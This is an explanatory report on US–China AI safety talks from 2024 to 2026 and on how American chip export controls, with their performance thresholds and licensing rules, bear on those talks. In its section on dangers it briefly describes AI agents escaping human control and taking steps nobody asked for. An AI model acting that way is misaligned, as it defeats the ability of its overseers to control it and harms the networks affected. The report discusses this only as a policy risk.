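# US–China talks on AI safety and the effect of chip export controls on their prospects

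## What the talks and the chip controls are, and why they affect each other

In November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips and, in the same week, discussed the dangers of AI with China's leader. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released a rule against what it calls remote access, in which Chinese companies rent time on advanced American chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That day President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should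 do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). A day later Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology to a country, or require a government licence for it. The talks run through two arrangements that the governments agreed on in September 2026. One is the AI Dialogue, an official forum on the risks and benefits of AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue because Trump prefers that name for the technology. The other is an incident channel, a direct line for either government to tell the other about a serious AI incident. Both are narrow, dealing with a few shared dangers and leaving the wider contest and the chip rules off the agenda. The difficulty is that the talks may not stay narrow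 while one side restricts the other's supply of computing power.

### Why chips are a point of pressure

Training a large AI model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few of them at a time, while an AI chip does thousands at once, and developers connect thousands of these chips in a data centre. The finished model needs the same kind of chip to answer its users. A developer short of chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers, however good its engineers are. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai call advanced chips a critical hardware foundation for AI.

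US rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that work with long and short numbers on one scale.

Very few companies can produce such chips. The American firm Nvidia designs the leading ones. Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, describe them as central to the AI build-out and list OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models run on them. Nvidia relies mainly on TSMC, a company in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out in DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what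 they left unresolved*, that even buying from Nvidia would therefore tie Chinese AI firms more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

Washington has leverage because Nvidia is an American company and because US controls also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its list of restricted foreign parties. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) now needs a BIS licence to send these companies the chips it has made for them. This requirement can apply to foundries in Asia.

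Three Nvidia product names recur in the dispute. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia made weaker for the Chinese market. The H200 is stronger, and Washington has allowed its sale to China under licence since December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a rule by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Blackwell is a later, more powerful generation of chips, which China may not buy.

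This pressure has limits. Beijing has itself held up purchases of H200 chips, and Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, a New York-based policy organisation, explains in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials disagree about whether buying them would deepen dependence on the United States. China also has leverage because American industry needs its rare earths and other minerals. A trade truce now restrains both sides. It suspended tariffs and some export restrictions in late 2025, and the governments have extended it to 10 January 2027.

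### The dangers under discussion

One danger is that AI agents act outside human control. An agent is an AI program that carries out long tasks by itself. It writes code, sends messages and operates other software, and it can take steps that nobody asked for. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, cites a growing number of incidents involving frontier systems, the most capable current models. The two countries have reason to set up an incident channel because an agent that escapes control in one can damage networks in the other, where officials may be unable to tell an accident from an attack.

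Another concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two governments would work out best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" (interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). A month earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model whose cyberattack capabilities *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) calls unprecedented. According to Lee, officials in Beijing at first took Mythos for American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that Chinese telecoms and logistics systems were exposed to tools that China could not obtain.

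Military misjudgement is another danger. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than an adversary. He argued that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. Liao also conceded that nobody has yet worked out many concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war, which makes it hard to write rules to prevent one.

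### Who handles what

The offices in charge of the talks overlap considerably with those in charge of the chip controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps most of them.

| Office | Part in AI talks | Part in the chip dispute |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks, which grew out of trade negotiations that he also leads | Helped write the November 2026 rule |
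| US Commerce Department | Houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main team for testing AI models | Its bureau BIS issues the rules, grants licences and enforces both |
| US State Department | Co-led the 2024 talks in Geneva; has a bureau for arms control | Helped draft the November rule |
| White House | Its National Security Council co-led the Geneva talks | The council directed the November rule along with the Treasury |
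| Vice-premier He Lifeng | Oversees trade negotiations with the United States, from which the AI talks grew | Handles the trade truce, which covers some export restrictions |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Led the Geneva talks for China; represents it in international AI forums | Objects publicly to US controls |
| Chinese Commerce Ministry | Can take part, without authority over AI policy at home | Runs China's own export controls; threatens countermeasures |

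Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, is also pressing for tighter chip controls. On 13 November he complained on television that Commerce "has the pen" on export controls and had for months delayed a restriction that several departments wanted, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the new rule days later. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chinese officials who discuss runaway agents with Bessent are therefore dealing with someone whose department helped write the restriction they are protesting against.

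According to Asia Society, neither China's Foreign Ministry nor its Commerce Ministry can direct the army, the security services or the economic planners, so the Chinese officials at the table may be unable to deliver what they promise. Washington has a similar problem, because CAISI can test models but cannot regulate them. Asia Society argues that approval from the two presidents, without offices that have both the expertise and the authority to follow up, produces "a channel rather than a process".

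### Dialogue, confidence-building measure, arms control

News reports often use "agreement", "guardrails" and "cooperation" for three quite different things.

A dialogue is a series of meetings at which officials exchange views without making binding commitments. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was a dialogue, and it ended without a joint statement or a common project. Diplomats use "Track 2" for meetings among scholars, former officials and company staff who do not speak for their governments, and "Track 1.5" for meetings where officials join them. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a Track 1.5 meeting held in Beijing in August 2026. Ideas often start in Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings, but only governments can adopt them.

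A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. The incident channel fits this definition because it would not oblige either country to build fewer or weaker models. It would require each government to answer the other's calls and tell the truth, which is a real demand because reporting an incident also reveals a weakness.

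An arms-control agreement sets limits and provides for verification, so that each side can check that the other complies. An AI agreement of this kind might cap the computing power that goes into a single model, or ban some use of AI in weapons. Washington and Beijing have no such agreement. Asia Society does not expect the present talks to produce a single treaty like this, and foresees one to two years of work towards a looser mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and modest confidence-building measures.

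One outcome of the Shenzhen meeting is hard to categorize. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to VOA, the agreement appears in no written statement from the meeting, so the two sides have no common text defining which decisions it covers and no way to check compliance. It resembles a limit on weapons, but for now it is something the two leaders said to each other in a dialogue, by the US account.

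### Linkage, and what would count as a result

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Suppose two neighbours share a stairwell and both want a smoke alarm in it, but one refuses to pay her half until the other gives up a disputed parking space. The parking dispute now delays the alarm, even though it would protect them both and neither objects to its price.

Washington and Beijing already link issues in trade by exchanging concessions on export controls, and they could come to bargain over AI safety in the same way. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, recalls in the DigiChina forum that each government pledged in October 2025 to avoid major escalation, especially through American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions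 to affiliates of listed companies.

A government can object to the chip controls during AI talks without linking the two subjects. The Chinese delegation did so at Geneva, Geopolitechs reports, and both governments still described the meeting as constructive. The objection would have become linkage if the Chinese had made the next meeting conditional on relief from the controls. In Shenzhen the two subjects were more separate, at least in public. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's official account, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, although China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier.

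In this report, a result of the talks is a specific commitment or arrangement on a named AI danger that both governments acknowledge in writing and that gives somebody something definite to do or to refrain from doing. A friendly readout, an agreement to meet again, or an unexplained promise of guardrails does not count. The November 2024 statement, in which the two sides affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, barely qualifies because it names a danger and a commitment but includes no means of checking compliance. An arrangement such as the incident channel fully counts as a result only when officials at both ends can use it.

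Some people would expect less of the talks. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that talking is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going". She is probably right that this has value, but it helps one government's intelligence, and both sides could gather such information for years without making anyone safer from a runaway AI agent.

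The effect of the controls is the difference between what the talks produce and what they would have produced if the controls had been looser or absent. The controls help if they lead to a result that one side would otherwise have refused. A shortage of chips might make Beijing more willing to accept safety commitments in the hope of relief, or a secure lead might make Washington more willing to share information. The controls harm the talks if they block, delay or weaken a result that was within reach, for instance because Beijing cancels a meeting in protest or sends officials with no authority. They make no difference if the outcome has other causes. The two governments could reach an agreement despite any dispute over chips because they fear the same danger, or the talks could fail without any dispute because neither government has an office able to carry out what the leaders approved.

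The effect on the talks also depends on whether we mean the controls as a whole, which go back to the Biden administration, or a new restriction. Negotiators can get used to a standing rule, but a new one issued three days before a summit looks like a deliberate signal, even if it wasn't meant as one.

The events of November 2026 fit all three answers. The leaders met, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This is evidence only that a new restriction need not stop a meeting. Comparing the periods after Washington loosened its rules with those after it tightened them would be more informative, but even then the causes are hard to separate. The two presidents agreed to start an AI dialogue in May 2026, four months after the H200 rule and one month after the release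 of Mythos, and either could have prompted the agreement.

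## The official AI talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The two governments first agreed to talk about AI when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They set up the present dialogue almost three years later. In its official account of the meeting, the White House reported that both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between officials. China's account listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the outcomes. The leaders did not promise to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, although some newspapers had predicted that they would.

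Xi agreed to the talks even though Washington had tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, four weeks before the meeting. The talks took place six months after the meeting. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold them that spring.

### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao led the Chinese side. He was a diplomat who handled relations with Washington as head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, but his delegation included officials who dealt with AI domestically, from China's science ministry, economic planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry.

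American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. They wanted to explain their government's view of AI risk and hear China's. Afterwards the National Security Council called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also called it constructive, and said its delegation had backed the United Nations as the main channel for global AI rules and protested against American restrictions. The Commerce Department had given China a new reason to protest a week earlier, when it revoked some companies' licences to sell chips to the Chinese firm Huawei.

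The governments never held a second round. They did support each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that year, and when Sullivan visited Beijing in August, China mentioned plans for another meeting in its account of his talks with Wang. Neither government has publicly explained why that meeting did not happen.

The US election calendar is one likely reason for the gap in talks. Biden had only months left in office by then, and Donald Trump, who took over in January 2025, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day. The American officials who had run the Geneva talks left with Biden. Their departure and the change of president explain the lack of talks in 2025 quite well, but are a weaker explanation for the months between May and November 2024, when the same officials were still in their jobs and both governments said they wanted to continue.

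The better explanation for those months may be that Geneva gave neither side much reason to meet again soon. The Chinese had raised the chip restrictions with American officials who were under instructions not to discuss them. The Americans had heard from a ministry that, as Asia Society points out, cannot direct China's army or security services. The chip controls may therefore have done some harm, because part of a short meeting went to a complaint that nobody present could settle. There is no public sign that they did more harm than that, and Beijing did not publicly demand relief from the controls as a condition for a second round.

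### Lima, November 2024

At their last meeting as presidents, on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the nuclear commitment, and for almost two years it was the only specific commitment on AI they shared.

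The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, satellites and radars detect a launch, analysts judge whether the signal is real, and planners prepare options. An AI system could still interpret the radar data that persuades a president that missiles are on the way, and the president might have ten minutes to question that interpretation. The two governments also did not define control, so a person who approves whatever a machine recommends would nominally be in control.

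The commitment also required little of either government, since the United States had already declared a similar policy in 2022 and China was not known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. It was useful because China had now endorsed the principle, and later negotiators could start from a sentence that both presidents had accepted. Neither government withdrew the statement after Washington issued another large package of chip restrictions on 2 December, about two weeks after Lima.

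### Beijing, May 2026

The two countries' presidents did not agree on anything further about AI for eighteen months. Trump paid a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Geopolitechs reported that China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit. Scholars at Fudan University believe the visit brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue".

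The two governments also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at this summit, both with clearer jobs than the AI dialogue, which had no public participant list, agenda or date. Introducing specialists' assessments of the visit, DigiChina wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

The first item in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit was an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The September documents repeat this phrase but change the basis to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats habitually ask Washington for respect, so they probably added the word. Such small changes are worth noticing because, in much of this record, the two sides have produced only wording.

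Nothing more became public about the AI dialogue until 21 July, when Reuters reported that officials were planning it, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected the risks of the most capable models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators, citing the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, claimed that the Americans had asked for the meeting out of fear of losing the AI race.

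### New York, 20 September 2026

The talks to prepare for Xi's visit took place in New York over the preceding weekend. Bessent led the American side, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Both delegations had changed completely since the 2024 Geneva meeting, which diplomats and national security staff had run. In New York, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI as part of a trade meeting.

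According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. He and Greer also announced that the Board of Trade was ready to begin work.

China said much less. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily, has a headline about AI but only one short sentence on it, which does not say what was discussed or mention the American proposal. The rest of the report is about trade. He Lifeng may have lacked permission to announce anything before Xi did. For several days, the only public description of the alert system came from the United States, which had proposed it.

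The US and China had already discussed AI in Geneva before the September talks, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described as their first AI dialogue. The description is fair in that Trump's officials were starting again with different people and a different purpose. Washington had gone to Geneva to compare views, whereas in New York it asked for a specific arrangement.

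### Washington, 25 September 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House on Thursday 24 September. Their public remarks did not suggest that they were about to agree on safeguards. Beforehand, Trump had written that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

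For most of the next day it looked as if the summit had produced nothing formal on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an assessment for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, said on 25 September that the leaders had finished without a formal agreement on AI, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet that included the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. China's State Council confirmed both on Saturday.

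The governments issued separate texts, but the AI passages match almost clause for clause, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
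| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments evidently negotiated one text and then each published its own version. The versions differ most visibly in what they call the technology. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but China's English version uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless for now because the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general, but it would matter if someone later took the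 term literally. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was not superintelligent and that the channel did not apply. A one-line definition would prevent this, but neither government has published one.

The difference over the date is even smaller. The Chinese wording specifies the month when China was to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries in Shenzhen, while the American wording would also have allowed an exchange in October. A meeting during the summit would satisfy both.

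The American text also describes the dialogue as already "established", while in the Chinese text the two countries agree to establish it. But both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments were counting one that had already happened. The New York talks seem to be the only candidate. That is a low standard for an AI exchange, since AI was only one item in a meeting about trade.

None of these differences reveals a real disagreement. The points missing from both texts are more telling. Xi had told Trump on Thursday that the two sides could keep up their discussions and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", in ChinaTechNews's translation. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, also reports from China's readout that Xi offered to prevent misuse jointly. The agreed passages include the exchange of views but omit the offer on misuse, even though Bessent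 had made it an aim in May to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. They also omit intellectual property, which Asia Times had expected near the top of the agenda. Perhaps the drafters kept only what they could settle in a week.

They did keep one definite task, setting up the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

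AI was a small part of a broad set of documents. The two sides also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and reached a consensus on lower tariffs for $30 billion worth of goods in each direction. Officials began to act on these other promises within weeks, which makes them a useful comparison for progress on AI.

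### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new chip rule came six days later.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on the margins of the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump's opening remarks covered oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the Board of Trade and sales of American farm goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultant at the summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with something easy. With so many topics to cover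 and interpreters taking up part of the hour, the presidents can have spent only a few minutes on AI.

The main source for what Trump and Xi said about AI in those minutes is Bessent, who described it to CNBC a day later. He gave at least three versions in one interview, and they are not equivalent. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

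Many warships carry guns that can track and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule that humans must be involved in any military decision might forbid this automatic mode, or at least require a person to approve each burst. A rule about launching major operations would not affect the guns. It would also let an AI system choose hundreds of bombing targets once a general had ordered the campaign. No government is likely to launch a war without a human involved, so under the third version the two presidents gave up almost nothing.

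"Involved" is also weaker than the wording used in Lima, where the two countries said that humans must keep control, because a person who is involved may only be watching. The Shenzhen outcome covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima one, but it is less solid because it rests on one official's recollection on television, while the Lima commitment was published.

China's account of the meeting supports part of what Bessent said. Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". This is close to what Xi had said at the White House in September. Xinhua's report presents human control as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions. As far as is publicly known, Beijing has neither confirmed nor contradicted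 what Bessent said.

It is unclear whether the White House has issued its own readout. It published fact sheets within days of the Beijing and Washington summits, but news reports on Shenzhen cite no such document. If one exists, it apparently omits the military agreement, because VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included it.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", Anews reports. Its subjects included nuclear risk reduction, reform of the United Nations, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The declaration was an opportunity to put a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons in writing,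 and with Russia's signature it would have gone further than Lima, but AI is not among the subjects the newspaper lists.

On 20 November, Trump promised "joint guardrails" on the grounds that superintelligence "may be too super", KJZZ reports. This was a considerable change for him. In September he had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and at the APEC summit itself he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. The announcement shows that Trump now saw some advantage in being known for an AI agreement with China, even in the week of the new chip rule. It is unclear whether Xi thought he had agreed to guardrails, and there seems to be no Chinese statement that says so.

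### What has happened since

Both governments had promised another exchange by or in November, and neither appears to have announced a session of the AI Dialogue that month. This does not prove that none took place. Officials could have met quietly in Shenzhen while the presidents were there. But the two governments publicised several of their other meetings at the time, including some on sensitive subjects:

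| Body | Meeting in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Military working group on crisis communications and prevention | Washington, 2 and 3 November |
| Board of Trade, first meeting | By video, 13 November |
| Military working group on safety at sea | Shanghai, 18 to 20 November |
| Board of Trade, farm trade group | Beijing, 23 and 24 November |

The dates of the military meetings come from The Korea Times, the date of the board's first meeting from Ng, and the farm group's date from Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Board of Trade is the closest comparison to the AI dialogue. The presidents agreed to both at their May summit, and their negotiators prepared both in New York. By the end of November, the board had met and had a working group discussing product rules for farm goods. If AI officials had held a first formal session, it would probably have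 been at least briefly reported.

The two governments may still consider the promise kept. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" to mean the meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen. If the governments count that, they have now held two exchanges under the AI Dialogue without their AI specialists spending a day together discussing only AI. Geneva, despite its faults, was such a meeting. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published in September, referred to "the next round", a term diplomats usually use for a session of officials. This suggests that Beijing may have had more in mind than a meeting of the presidents.

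There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, much as the White House had said in September. Neither government has named the office that would answer calls or reported testing the channel. They may be building it in secret, but that would be odd because the channel is meant to reassure.

Two months is a short time for this kind of work. The two armed forces have been drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing made public after Xi's September visit. They were still finalising it in November, and progress had been slow because officials within the US administration disagreed, according to The Korea Times. If armed forces that have discussed encounters at sea for decades need this long, officials starting from nothing on AI will probably need longer. The delay in the AI talks would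 therefore be weak evidence about the effect of the chip controls. The military groups met in the same month as the new chip rule, one of them in the same week, so the rule evidently did not stop all contact between the two governments. It could still have set back the AI talks, where Bessent is involved on both sides of the dispute, though nobody has said publicly that it did.

The presidents could next discuss AI at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami in December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times reported at the start of December that the summit was days away. No AI item is publicly known to be on the agenda, such as a session of the dialogue, the opening of the incident channel or a text for the joint guardrails. The trade truce, which expires on 10 January, will be a more urgent subject for the leaders.

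## How the chip controls work and how far they limit China

In Geneva in 2024, China's delegates complained about American technology restrictions. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over a new restriction. In between, Washington stopped the sale of one Nvidia chip to China, allowed it again, and then approved another that is more than six times as fast. The pressure the controls put on Beijing depends on which chips they block and what Chinese companies can get by other routes.

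### How a chip comes under control

BIS judges a chip mainly by two numbers. One is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Nvidia's data sheets often list a speed that the chip reaches only by skipping zeros in the data, which is twice the speed the rules count. The H200's data sheet, for example, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the rules count 1,979 trillion, and the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

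The other number is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it in October 2023 so that companies couldn't evade the main limit simply by splitting one large chip into several small ones and wiring them together in the data centre. A quarter of an H200 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit of 4,800. But its area would also be a quarter as large, so its density would still be 19.4, far above what the rules allow.

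A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it meets any one of these tests:

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia's published specifications give these results for four of its chips:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
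|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | about 2,000 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | about 8,000 |

The H20 passes all three tests, two of them narrowly. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is a little below 3.2. A chip 2 per cent faster would have needed a licence. The H20 and the H200 have the same area because Nvidia based them on the same silicon and disabled much of it in the H20. Nvidia's engineers evidently designed the H20 to fit just within the limits.

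The H200's TPP is more than three times the main limit, too far above it for such trimming to work, so Washington could let the chip into China only by changing how it decides on licences. To export a chip above a threshold, the seller has to apply to BIS, which consults other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant has an exceptional case, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application on its merits. Switching from the first policy to the second can therefore quickly open the way for sales of a chip without any change in the thresholds.

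### From the first controls to the H20

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered a chip if its TPP reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The A100, then widely used for AI, met both tests. Nvidia kept the A100's processing speed but cut its connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It modified the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train V3, one of the models that made it famous.

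In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, which brought both Chinese versions under control, and added the density test. BIS says these rules reinforce those of 2022 and aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also extended the licence requirement to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those places, wherever they take delivery. Nvidia responded to the new rules with the H20.

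The December 2024 package was aimed more at China's own production. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese company that designs a good processor still needs this memory, and few firms can make it. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

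The Biden administration added two more rules in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip foundries check their customers more carefully. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

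In April 2025 Trump's officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China after all, because of the speed of the chip's memory and connections. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it reads its memory faster than the H100 does, and TPP does not measure memory speed. When a trained model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

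Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences. Late that month Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, and they later discouraged its customers from buying the chip. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The published thresholds did not change during this period, but anyone in Beijing who planned a data centre around the H20 that year would have learned that American permission could be withdrawn and restored within a few months.

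### The H200 and its missing shipments

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms in January. BIS reviews export applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD lists a TPP of about 20,900 for its MI325X, the H200's American competitor, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above that. The B200 is well above both limits.

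To qualify for this review, an applicant has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Exports to China must not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The total TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States.
- No military or intelligence user may receive the chips or rent time on them, and the buyer has to screen its customers.
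- The applicant has to list foreign customers from China and several other countries who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

Buyers that rent out the chips as a cloud service face another condition. Unless BIS agrees, neither they nor their customers may transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Taken literally, this would stop a cloud customer from training a model on H200s and publishing it for anyone to download, which is how many leading Chinese developers release their work. BIS would probably struggle to find out which chips a published model was trained on.

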